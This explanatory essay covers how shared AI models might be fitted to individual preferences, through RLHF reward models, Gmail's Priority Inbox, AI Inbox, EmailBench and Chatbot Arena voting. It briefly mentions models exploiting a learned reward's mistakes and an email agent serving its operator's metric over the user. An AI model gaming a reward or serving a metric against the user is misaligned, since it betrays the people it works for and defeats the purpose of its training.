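# Aligning shared AI models to one user's own preferences

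## How a shared model learns what people want

Alignment is the part of AI research that aims to make a system behave as people want. Developers usually collect judgments from many people, pool them, and use them to train a shared model, which has the same weights for every user. Personalised alignment is the attempt to fit that model to one person, whose preferences may differ from the group's.

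Suppose that on a Thursday afternoon a colleague emails a draft client report to two teammates who do the same job and asks for comments by Monday. One reads slowly and likes to sleep on a draft before commenting, so he wants the email at the top of his inbox right away. The other reads every draft in one sitting on Monday morning, and an alert on Thursday would only break her concentration. An assistant that ranks the email first for both of them would be wrong about her, and it could not learn how their preferences differ from the wording of the email.

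Triage means deciding which incoming items a person should see now, later or never. Filtering removes items, and prioritisation puts the rest in order. Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Argo*, describe how Outlook already uses behavioural signals to divide mail between a "Focused" and an "Other" tab, while Apple Mail lets users mark important senders. Their own system gives each email a priority from 1 to 5 and four yes-or-no labels: whether it is urgent, and whether it needs a reply, an action or a meeting. Small, cheap models do most of the labelling, and Ray and colleagues grade them by how closely they match the labels of GPT-4.1, a large OpenAI model. This grading serves their aim of cutting costs, but it doesn't include recipients' opinions, so a high grade is not evidence that a label suited the person who got the email.

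### From comparisons to a reward

The models behind chatbots learn what people want largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic recipe in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
2. They collect preference comparisons, each of which records that a person chose one of two outputs over the other. On these they train a reward model, a second model that scores how much people will like an output.
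3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers. According to Lambert, it is still the stage where models learn style and other preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

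*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early and influential case from OpenAI. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. This step used about 33,000 prompts. The comparisons were used to train a reward model, which was a language model with its last layer removed so that it output a single number instead of text. In the final step, the language model was trained to raise that score, with a penalty that held it close to its starting point, because a model trained too hard to raise a learned score ends up exploiting the score's mistakes.

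A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the choices to the scores. It assumes that every output has some positive strength, and that the chance of a judge picking a over b is a's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as exp(r), where the score r can be any number, then dividing top and bottom by the strength of a gives

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

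If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that a wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose a and 1.31 if the person chose b. An unlikely choice therefore changes the weights more than a likely one.

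The score r(x, y) depends on the prompt x and the answer y, but not on the user. It is an aggregate reward because it is fitted to comparisons from all the contractors. A score difference of 1 in favour of answer a fits equally well whether each person chooses a about 73% of the time, or 73 people in 100 always choose it and the other 27 never do. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the personalised version as r(x, y, u), where u is the user. A reward model whose scores depend on the user is a personal reward model.

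Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their aggregate preferences came from contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed the researchers' instructions. The contractors worked on prompts that other people had written and had to guess what each writer wanted. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find that annotators still supply the "human preferences", while most end users have little say in the design.

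There is still a good argument for pooling people's preferences. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the held-out contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. People evidently agree on much of what makes an answer good, at least within a small group working from the same instructions.

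### Why people's labels differ

Any two of the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The disagreement could come from error, differences between groups of people, or differences between individuals. Only differences between individuals call for a model of the single user. The InstructGPT data can't be used to separate these causes, because most comparisons went to only one contractor each to limit costs. To separate them, a developer needs several people to judge the same item and some of them to judge it twice.

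Researchers have found a lot of error when they asked people to make the same judgment twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ChatGPT users compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better, which is not far from the 50% expected by chance.

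The sample is small, but it gives an idea of how accurate any personal model could be. If a person picks her real favourite four times in five, and her slips are independent, two of her answers to the same question will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicted her real favourite would still be right about only 80% of her choices.

Carelessness doesn't explain all of this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels express no preference at all. It reports that one person in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, on harmful requests, people rated two wordings of the same request more than 30 points apart in about 17% of cases. Unclear criteria also cause annotators to disagree. If one takes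 "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, their labels can differ even when each is perfectly consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that anyone personalising a reward model should first check whether the annotators have stable preferences. This is a serious objection to fitting models to individuals on a handful of labels. The objection is strongest for trivial exchanges and contested values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences where one output is clearly better.

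Preferences also differ between groups. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous chatbots side by side and pick the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The average difference was 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model from the French company Mistral came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Some of these shifts mean little, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close together to rank reliably, but a drop from second to tenth is hard to dismiss.

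Studies disagree about how well demographic groups predict an individual's judgments. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that demographic traits influence labels on socially charged questions such as toxicity but explain little on tasks such as judging whether two words are similar. In an earlier experiment, a model with a separate layer for each demographic group did no better than one with people assigned to groups at random. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), which recounts that experiment, tested combinations of traits instead of single traits and found that they explained a substantial part of the variation. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because each added trait shrinks the group, and a long enough list of traits comes close to describing one person.

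The remaining preferences are idiosyncratic, meaning that neither a person's group membership nor the average user's preferences predict them. An example is the preference of the colleague who saves her drafts for Monday. She would make the same choice next week, which distinguishes her preference from an error.

### Why sorting depends on the recipient

In a chat, the person who reads the answer also wrote the question, which reveals a lot about what she knows and wants. An email, a news story or a post comes from someone else and reaches many people in identical form. A score that depends only on the item is the same for every recipient. Pooling more judgments makes that score a better estimate of what recipients want on average, but not of what a particular recipient wants.

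*A Content-Based Approach to Email Triage Action Prediction* (Mukherjee and Jiang, 2019) models the probability that a person will reply to an incoming email as a function f(e, u) of the email e and the recipient u. The data came from a defunct technology company and covered 268 recipients and 429,084 received emails, counting a message to several people once for each recipient. Recipients replied to 8 to 10% of these emails.

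The shared model used the same weights for every employee, but it received each employee's own user profile along with the email. A user profile is any stored description of one user, whether text, numbers or weights. Here it summarised up to ten recent emails that the person had answered and up to ten that the person had not.

Mukherjee and Jiang measured how often a model scored a random answered email above a random unanswered one. Guessing would give 0.5. Their best single model scored 0.777, but 0.725 when the recipient's profile included only answered emails, so the emails a person ignores evidently help predict which ones she will answer. A rival method that learned a fixed set of numbers for each employee scored 0.713. All three models used information about the recipient, so these results don't show how well a model without a profile would do.

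The comparison also matters for cold start, when a system has little or no data on a new user. A fixed set of numbers per employee can't help someone who joined after training. A profile made from the inbox begins to work once mail arrives, and it needs only a few emails. Three answered and three unanswered emails gave 0.768, better than twenty answered ones alone. The shortage is often worse for chatbots. Xie and colleagues note that one user's feedback is frequently too sparse to learn from, so many methods also use data from users with similar tastes.

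A reply is an imperfect sign that a message matters. People answer trivial questions out of politeness, and a notice that the office is closed tomorrow matters without needing an answer. Revealed preferences are inferred from behavior such as replies, clicks and reading time, while stated preferences are what users say they want. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between explicit and implicit preferences. It describes explicit preferences as precise but scarce, since people are often unwilling or unable to spell out their wishes, and sometimes unaware of them. Implicit preferences are plentiful but noisy and inconsistent.

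Preference comparisons are hard to classify as either stated preferences or behavioural signals. Ouyang and colleagues describe their contractors' choices as stated preferences, whereas Guan and colleagues count comparative judgments among the behavioural signals. A person who compares two outputs is answering a question, but she doesn't have to explain her choice.

### Where a personal difference can be stored

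A system can store what it learns about one user in four main places. The simplest is a threshold. For example, the shared model scores emails the same way for everyone, but each user has her own cut-off above which an email counts as important. The second is a few numbers in a reward model that represent how much the user cares about qualities the model measures for everyone, such as brevity. The third is text in the prompt, such as a note that she reads drafts on Monday mornings, which the model receives with each request. The fourth is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train for each user on top of a frozen model. Guan and colleagues put its size at less than 1% of the model's parameters.

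## Gmail's Priority Inbox: one ranking model with a correction for each user

Priority Inbox, a Gmail feature from 2010, stored what it learned about each user as a personal threshold and a set of small corrections to the weights of a shared model. Microsoft researchers had tried to rank each person's mail about a decade earlier, using a different idea of what makes a message important.

### Microsoft's Priorities prototypes

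The Priorities prototypes, which Microsoft Research built in the late 1990s, scored each email by what the user would lose through delay, because even a very important message can sometimes wait. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), a 1999 conference paper reposted in 2013, calls this the criticality of the message.

The training examples came from the user's own mail, sorted by hand into classes such as time-critical and normal. Each class had a fixed loss per hour. A classifier learned from these examples to estimate the probability that a new message belonged to each class. It used the sender's position in the company, whether the user had ever replied to that person, how many people received the message, and wording such as "as soon as possible". The expected criticality of a message is the average of the classes' hourly losses, weighted by those probabilities.

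Suppose that the user loses 10 points for each hour she is late in reading a time-critical message, and 1 point for each hour she is late in reading a normal one. If the classifier gives a message a 30% chance of being time-critical, its expected criticality is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 points an hour. If she won't check her inbox for another two hours, an alert now prevents a loss of 7.4 points. The most advanced prototype compared this benefit with the disruption an alert would cause, which it estimated from evidence such as her calendar, her typing and the sound in her office.

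This scheme can represent the colleague who reads drafts on Monday mornings, since she loses nothing if the draft waits until then.

The evidence that the system worked is thin because it comes from one author, who had helped to design it. The author scored 200 messages from three days of mail on a scale from 1 to 100, and the scores correlated closely with the classifier's estimates (0.9). Users at Microsoft could run a default classifier or train their own by labelling mail.

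### Predicting whether the user will act

*The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, 2010) describes how Google used people's behaviour to rank their mail, because it wanted a ranking that worked without any labelling. The system counted a message as important if the user acted on it within a set period, for example by opening it, replying to it or correcting its label. The period started less than 24 hours after delivery, to give people time to react, and ended some days later, because storing the data for longer was expensive. People who took longer than that to deal with their mail produced no training data.

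Under this definition, the system could learn that a person would deal with a message, but not that she would rather see it later, a distinction Priorities did make. If the window includes Monday, both colleagues who received the draft report act on it in time, so it counts as equally important for both.

The model used several hundred features of each message:

- Social features described the relationship between sender and recipient, such as the share of that sender's mail that the recipient reads.
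- Content features included recent words in the subject line that had gone along with the recipient acting, or not acting, on a message.
- Thread features recorded what the user had already done in the conversation, for example whether she had started it.
- Label features came from the labels that the user's own filters applied.

Most of these features depend on the recipient. If one person always reads a newsletter and another never opens it, its feature values differ between them, so even the shared model gives it different scores. But the shared model can't give the same feature different weights for different people. One user may read everything from her manager but consider little of it urgent, while for another, a high reading rate may be a reliable sign of importance.

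Personal weights cover that difference. The score of a message is the sum of a shared part and a personal part, and the familiar curve from the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a probability that the user will act:

s = Σ fᵢgᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i, gᵢ is its shared weight and wᵢ is the user's personal weight. The second sum also includes features that exist only for that user. Because the two sums are added together, the personal weights hold only the difference between this user and the shared model. If a feature matters to her as much as it does to everyone else, its personal weight stays near zero. A new user's personal weights are all zero, so she gets the shared model's ranking, which solves the cold start problem. Google could also improve the shared model at any time, and every user would benefit without losing her corrections.

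### How one email changes the weights

After the time window closes, the system compares its prediction with what happened. The error e is 1 − p if the user acted on the message and −p if she had the opportunity but did not. If she had no opportunity to see the message, the error is set at zero and nothing changes. Each personal weight then moves according to this rule:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + fᵢ × sgn(e) × max(|e| − ε, 0) / (‖f‖² + 1/(2C))

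sgn(e) is +1 or −1 and sets the direction of the change. The tolerance ε makes the system ignore small errors, which is useful when the data are noisy. The term ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared feature values, which equals the number of active features when every feature is 0 or 1. Dividing by it spreads the correction over the active features. C sets how strongly the system reacts to a single message.

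An example with invented numbers shows the size of a step. Suppose the shared score of an email is −0.4 and the user's personal weights are still zero. The predicted probability is then 1 / (1 + exp(0.4)), or 0.40. The user replies, so the error is 0.60. With three active features, a tolerance of 0.1 and C = 0.5, each feature's personal weight rises by (0.60 − 0.1) / (3 + 1), or about 0.125. The total score rises by three times that amount, to about −0.03, so the prediction for the next email with the same features is 0.49.

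Suppose another user gets an email with the same score and ignores it. The error is −0.40, each weight falls by about 0.075, and the next prediction is 0.35. After one message each, the two users' predictions differ by 14 percentage points, while the shared weights have stayed the same.

Aberdeen and colleagues used a higher C for evidence they trusted more. Correcting a label by hand is direct evidence of what the user wants, so it counted for more than opening an email. With C = 5 instead of 0.5, the reply in the example would have raised the prediction to 0.52. Personal models also had a higher C than the shared model, and new users' models had the highest, so that they adapted quickly at the start.

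Updating a model takes little computation, which mattered because there were millions to update. Each processor core handled about 35 users per second, or a million users in roughly eight hours. After training, Google deleted the features it had taken from messages, and team members debugging the system looked only at features and models from their own accounts.

Google's update rule applies the same C to every feature in a message, although people differ much more on some features than on others. Microsoft later used that fact in Clutter, an Office 365 filter for mail that the user would probably ignore. Winn explains in *Learning as emails arrive* that the developers first used data from a community of users to estimate each feature's average weight and how much that weight varied from person to person. A new user started with the average weights. Her behaviour then changed a weight quickly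 if people tended to differ on it, as they did on emails they had sent to themselves, and slowly if nearly everyone agreed.

In a test on ten users, a model that learned from one person alone needed 400 to 500 emails before its performance settled. The model with the community averages did well from the start. Its average precision, which is high when the emails a person answered rank near the top, was 41.8% at first and 43.2% after 500 emails. So most of the benefit came from other people's data, and learning about the individual added only 1.4 points. Ten users are too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason not to assume that personal weights must bring a large gain.

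### Why users had to set their own thresholds

A ranking doesn't determine how many messages to mark as important. Priority Inbox marked a message if its score was above the user's threshold, but Aberdeen and colleagues couldn't set this threshold from users' behaviour. Users differed hugely in how much mail they wanted marked as important, and these differences had no visible connection with what they did in their inboxes.

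One reason is that people open a lot of mail because it interests them, even when they wouldn't call it important. Another is that users disagree about whether it is worse to miss an important message or to see an unimportant one marked as important. If a user minds a missed message nine times as much as a false alarm, the system should mark every message with at least a 10% chance of being important, which corresponds to a score of about −2.2. For a user who minds both mistakes equally, the cut-off should be 50%, or a score of 0. These two users could open and answer exactly the same emails, so their actions show how likely they are to respond but not how much each mistake bothers them.

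Google therefore asked users to help set the threshold. If a user kept marking messages the same way, for example as unimportant, the system immediately moved her threshold. The system thus used revealed preferences to rank messages and stated preferences to decide which ones counted as important.

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2011) found the same variation in a smaller group at IBM. In *EPIC*, they asked 11 employees to label a random selection of their own mail as high or low priority, which gave 2,064 labelled messages. Participants labelled 55% of their messages high priority on average, but one labelled only 27% that way. A classifier trained on everyone's labels wrongly promoted 23% of the low-priority messages, partly because it applied the average standard to stricter people. When Lu and colleagues slightly lowered the cut-off of their best system, it missed fewer than 4% of high-priority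 messages but promoted more low-priority ones. They hoped that a later version could adjust the cut-off from each user's behaviour and feedback, though Google's experience suggests that it would have to rely mostly on the feedback.

### How much personalisation helped

Aberdeen and colleagues tested each personal component on about 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand as important or unimportant. The shared model alone was wrong on 45% of them. Adding personal weights reduced the error to 38%, and then adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31%.

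The threshold is only one number per user, but it reduced the error as much as all the personal weights combined. Many of the mistakes evidently came from marking too much or too little mail as important, which better ranking would not have fixed.

These percentages don't measure error rates on ordinary mail, because people mostly mark a message when the system has got it wrong. The 160,000 markings therefore contain far more difficult cases than a normal inbox does. Markings also changed the thresholds and trained the personal models. Aberdeen and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test markings separate from those used for learning. If they didn't, the personal versions had an advantage. The order of the three results is more trustworthy than the exact gaps between them.

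Participants in IBM's test labelled randomly chosen messages, which avoids the selection problem, and the results support the same conclusion. The shared classifier alone was the least accurate. A personal classifier alone did better, and an equal mix of the two reached 74.7% accuracy. The best version reached 81.3%. If the user had named a sender or subject as her reason for an earlier message's priority, this version gave the same priority to a new message with that sender or subject. Otherwise, it used a mix that favoured the personal classifier. Lu and colleagues chose the proportions of the mix using the test results, so 81.3% is probably a little too high.

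On ordinary mail, Priority Inbox predicted correctly about 80% of the time whether a message would count as important by Google's definition. Most of its mistakes were messages it left unmarked that the user then opened. Aberdeen and colleagues argue that many of these were not really mistakes, because people read mail they consider unimportant. That is plausible, but it also means the accuracy figure measures how well the system predicted behaviour, and only indirectly how well it found important mail.

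Google also compared employees who used Priority Inbox with colleagues who received similar amounts of mail. The roughly 2,000 users spent 6% less time reading email overall and 13% less time reading unimportant email. Aberdeen and colleagues don't describe the comparison as randomised. Employees who choose to use a sorting tool may already be quicker with their email, and matching people on mail volume doesn't remove that difference. It is also unclear from the time saved whether anyone missed an important message.

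### How demoted mail comes to look unimportant

The system learns from what users do with their mail, but it also determines where that mail appears. Users pay less attention to the lower part of the inbox, so they are less likely to open a message there. When they don't open it, the system records the message as unimportant, lowers the weights of its features, and puts the next similar message there too.

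Suppose a user would open half of the emails from her neighbourhood association if they appeared at the top of her inbox, but only a fifth if they appeared further down. The system puts a message at the top if the predicted probability that she will open it is above 0.4. If the association's first emails land at the top, she opens half of them, the prediction stays around 0.5 and later ones also go to the top. If the first emails land lower down, she opens a fifth of them, the prediction settles well below 0.4 and later ones stay lower down too. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but the prediction matches her behaviour each time, so more data of the same kind won't correct it.

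Google's own results show signs of this effect. Accuracy was 2 or 3% higher among active users of Priority Inbox, which Aberdeen and colleagues attribute to presentation bias, the influence of a message's position on what people do with it. The system appeared more accurate partly because it had changed the behaviour it was built to predict.

The rule to ignore messages the user had no opportunity to see gives only limited protection, because Google judged opportunity by when the user had last been active in Gmail. Someone who logs in but never scrolls down still counts as having had an opportunity to see the messages further down the page.

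Manual corrections can break the loop, but only if the user notices the message, and she is least likely to notice demoted ones. A developer could also move a few randomly chosen demoted messages to the top and see whether people open them. This would show how much of the neglect comes from the messages' position, but it would require making some rankings deliberately worse. Aberdeen and colleagues report no such test.

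### AI Inbox and other products in 2026

Gmail's newer feature for the same problem is AI Inbox, which runs on Google's Gemini models. It turns incoming mail into a list of suggested to-dos, such as paying a bill due tomorrow, and summaries grouped by topic. Google gave it to a group of testers in January 2026. Mehta (2026) reports in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that by October the company was extending it to business accounts, though only for English-speaking users in the United States.

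Google's launch announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, explains in general terms that the feature identifies the people who matter most to a user from how often she emails them, her contact list, and relationships it infers from the text of messages. Inferring relationships from text is a real advance on 2010. A language model can work out that a stranger is writing about the school the user's daughter attends, whereas Priority Inbox would have had little to go on beyond a few words in the subject line.

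Users can correct the result by marking a to-do as done, removing it, or rating it positively or negatively, according to Google's help page *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*. AI Inbox also leaves out messages the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed. The colleague who reads drafts on Monday could therefore snooze the report on Thursday, but she would have to do so herself each time.

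It is unclear what AI Inbox learns from these corrections. Android Authority reported at the launch that Google treats reading, archiving or deleting an email as a sign that the user has already seen the related task. That would be enough to clear the task from the list, but similar tasks wouldn't necessarily rank lower in future. In May, *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* (Kim, 2026) presented the option to dismiss unhelpful suggestions as a way to keep the list uncluttered. Neither Kim nor the help page mentions any effect of a dismissal or a rating on the user's own ranking. The help page also doesn't describe a setting for how many items a person wants to see, although the equivalent setting in Priority Inbox accounted for half of the measured improvement.

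Two design details could make the demotion loop worse. AI Inbox draws only on messages in the "Primary" tab, so it can't show an email that an earlier filter put under "Promotions". And when a user marks a topic as read, Gmail also marks all its emails as read in her normal inbox, even if she hasn't opened them. Read status would therefore be poor evidence of her interest, if Google uses it that way.

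Google's launch announcement, help page and May update contain no error rates to compare with the 45, 38 and 31% of 2010. The October announcement for business customers, which Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, has none either. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often AI Inbox picks the wrong messages or how much its information about the user helps.

Other email services have moved in the same direction. Digital Matters' *Email Marketing in the AI Inbox* (2026), a guide for marketers, lists Apple Mail's Priority Messages alongside AI Inbox. Its other examples are Yahoo Mail, which summarises messages, and Microsoft's Copilot, which does so in Outlook when the user asks. A summary can also be wrong for one reader by leaving out a detail she needed, but it doesn't determine whether she sees the message.

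Gmail may next start handling the mail itself. Gangwar (2026), in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, found unreleased text in the Gmail app for a button that hands a suggested to-do to Gemini. The text suggests that the user would review the result before Gemini completed the task. Google may never release the feature. If it does, a wrong guess about a user's priorities could lead to a wrong draft as well as draw attention to unimportant mail. An agent that handles mail can also end up optimizing its operator's metric instead of serving the user.

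### What tests of email agents measure

Researchers have begun to test such agents, but mostly on whether they can carry out instructions. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gave eight model configurations 206 tasks involving email, calendars, contacts and to-do lists. All the tasks used one invented mailbox of 65 messages, belonging to a persona based on an executive at the energy company Enron. The best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, even though 99.7% of its individual operations ran without an error.

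The pass rate is a poor guide to what email agents can do now. The runs date from May 2026, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. The test environment also caused some failures, because the agents had no tools for certain tasks and the mailbox could still show a message in its old place after they moved it.

In one task that resembles triage, the agent has to create three folders and move mail from automated senders into the first, messages flagged as highly important into the second, and the remaining unread mail into the third. Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow this procedure. It made 29 tool calls, created the three folders twice and ran out of steps before finishing. The request includes all the sorting rules, and the importance flags are already in the data, so the right answer would be the same for any owner of the mailbox.

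The grading doesn't test personal priorities either. A language model judges the agents' work on seven qualities, including correctness, completeness, safety and whether the agent took the right action, but not on whether the result suits the particular user. Thirty tasks name a different user, but the agents received the same executive's mailbox for those too.

Singh and colleagues left this task out despite demand for it. They chose their topics partly from records of requests to an earlier Outlook agent, and sorting and prioritising incoming mail was among the ten most common. To test it, they would need several people to label the same messages according to their own priorities. An agent that gave everyone the same ranking would then lose marks wherever those people disagreed.

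## Chatbot Arena votes: how far single users depart from the average

Votes on chatbots can also reveal disagreement between individuals, because thousands of people have voted on the same models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads two models' answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site pools the votes into one leaderboard.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, measured how far individual voters depart from the pooled ranking. Of the 13,383 users in a public release of the votes, they selected the 115 who had voted at least 25 times and ranked the models separately for each. They then compared each personal ranking with the pooled one, leaving out models the person had never judged.

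Gârbacea and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When they scored the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users were below 0.1. When they used Elo ratings, a system from chess, the average was 0.43. They conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most users. The 0.04 average would support that, but the 0.43 average, which comes from the same votes, is hard to reconcile with it.

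### Why the two methods disagree

Elo gives every model 1,000 points at the start and goes through a user's votes one at a time. Before each vote, it calculates the chance that model a will beat model b from their current ratings R:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

If a wins, it gains 32 × (1 − E) points and b loses the same number. When two models both have 1,000 points, the winner gains 16 and the loser drops 16. An upset changes both scores by more.

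The Bradley–Terry method uses the same curve as Elo, but in different units. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, as does a difference of 2.3 between two reward scores. The methods differ only in how they find the scores. Bradley–Terry fits them to all the votes at once, regardless of order, as reward-model training does.

Bradley–Terry is a better method than Elo when there are plenty of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena began with Elo and later switched because Bradley–Terry has a sounder statistical basis and can handle missing comparisons as long as its assumptions hold.

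A model's best-fitting score can be badly wrong when there are few votes. If a model won its only comparison, raising its score always makes that result more probable, so its best-fitting score is infinite. A model with one lucky win would then rank above a model that won nine of its ten comparisons. Elo would give the first model 1,016 points and the second about 1,100, if their opponents all stayed at 1,000. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) describe the same problem of infinite scores when one model wins every repeated comparison with another.

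Finite Bradley–Terry scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten a model in the other. Many users with a few dozen votes on 20 models won't meet that condition. The usual fix is to penalize extreme scores, but Gârbacea and colleagues don't mention doing this.

They instead attribute the gap to Bradley–Terry picking up personal tastes that Elo smooths towards the aggregate. But each user's Elo ratings use only that user's votes and start every model at 1,000 points, which pulls the ratings towards each other but not towards the order that other people prefer. Random errors in a user's votes wouldn't pull them towards that order either. The correlation of 0.43 is therefore evidence of shared taste, and the 0.04 probably has more to do with fitting scores to too few votes than with what people like.

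### How much of the disagreement is noise

Even the Elo figure probably overstates how much people differ, because each user cast few votes. The 115 users submitted an average of 59 different prompts each. If each prompt led to one vote between two models, each of the 20 models appeared in about six comparisons for an average user, and two or three for a user with 25 votes. The average user would have judged fewer than a third of the 190 possible pairs of models.

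A rough calculation shows what this does to the correlation. Suppose that all users have identical tastes, and that the models' true win rates against an average opponent have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Chance adds an error to each observed win rate, with a variance of about 0.25/n after n comparisons. The expected correlation between one user's results and the truth is then

0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.25/n)

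This gives a correlation of 0.59 with six comparisons per model and 0.43 with 2.5, so people who agreed completely would appear to disagree a good deal. The spread of 15 points is an assumption, and if the models differed more in quality, noise would explain less of the disagreement. With a spread of 25 points, six comparisons give 0.77, well above the correlation that Gârbacea and colleagues found.

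Gârbacea and colleagues could have tested whether these differences are personal by splitting each person's votes at random into two halves and ranking the models from each half. The differences would be personal if a person's two rankings resembled each other more than they resembled rankings from equally small samples of other people's votes. They report no such check. They give a confidence interval for the average correlation, from −0.01 to 0.10 for Bradley–Terry, but this only shows that the average over 115 users is close to zero, not that any one user would produce the same ranking again.

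Their better evidence that users really differ is a prediction test, because nobody can predict pure noise. They described the topics and writing style of each user's prompts in numbers, and trained a neural network on 97 users to predict each user's model scores from that description. On the other 18 users, the network's error was lower than the error from predicting the average scores for everyone, by 35% for Elo scores and 12% for Bradley–Terry scores. However, they also used those 18 users to choose the network's design, so these gains are probably too high.

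The test also can't show whether users rank models differently because they prefer different kinds of answers or because they need help with different tasks. A programmer and a historian may agree about what makes an answer good, but rank the models differently because one model is better at code. That difference justifies recommending them different models, but not training a model towards different ideas of a good answer.

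So some disagreement probably remains, but we can't tell from these votes how much. Repeating the analysis with newer data would be difficult. Aiyer and Shao note that by January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average, and the Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) don't identify the voters.

### What pooling does to disagreement

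A pooled reward model gives each answer one score, even when people really disagree about which answer is better. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model free to give any answer any score reproduces the share of votes on each pair. If 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, the reward model predicts that the first will win 60% of the time. It therefore gives the majority's choice a higher score, and training on that score pushes the language model towards the majority's answer for everyone.

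Li and colleagues also prove that the pooled prediction is further from the minority's preferences than from the majority's, and that the minority's gap grows as the majority gets larger. For example, if everyone is certain of their choice and users split 60–40, the pooled prediction of 60% is off by 40 points for the majority and 60 for the minority. With a 90–10 split, the prediction is off by 10 points for the majority and 90 for the minority.

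The majority result is exact only if one set of scores can match all the vote shares. That is always possible when people compare two answers to each prompt, but not always with three. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. The model would have to give B and C the same score to match the first two shares, but put B far above C to match the third.

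Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the model settles this conflict by ranking the answers as a Borda count would. Under this voting rule, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. The average scores are

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

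B wins, although most people prefer A to B.

This happens because each answer has only one score, which affects the predictions for all of its comparisons. Raising B's score makes B more likely to beat both A and C. The fit is best when each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. An answer's Borda score is exactly this total, so a higher Borda score leads to a higher reward. In the example, the best-fitting scores give these predictions:

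| Pair | People who prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for A add up to 1.2, as they should, but the model is wrong about whether most people prefer A or B. Its overall order is B, A, C, and nobody has that ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, a model that can give any answer any score, and a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. Real training only approximates these conditions, and how often each pair is compared matters a lot. If a developer collected far more comparisons between A and B than between the other pairs, the model would have to match the 60% more closely, and A would rank first. The developer's choice of comparisons can therefore change which answer ranks first even if nobody's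 preferences change.

Borda can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, as A does here. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known weakness. But B is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last.

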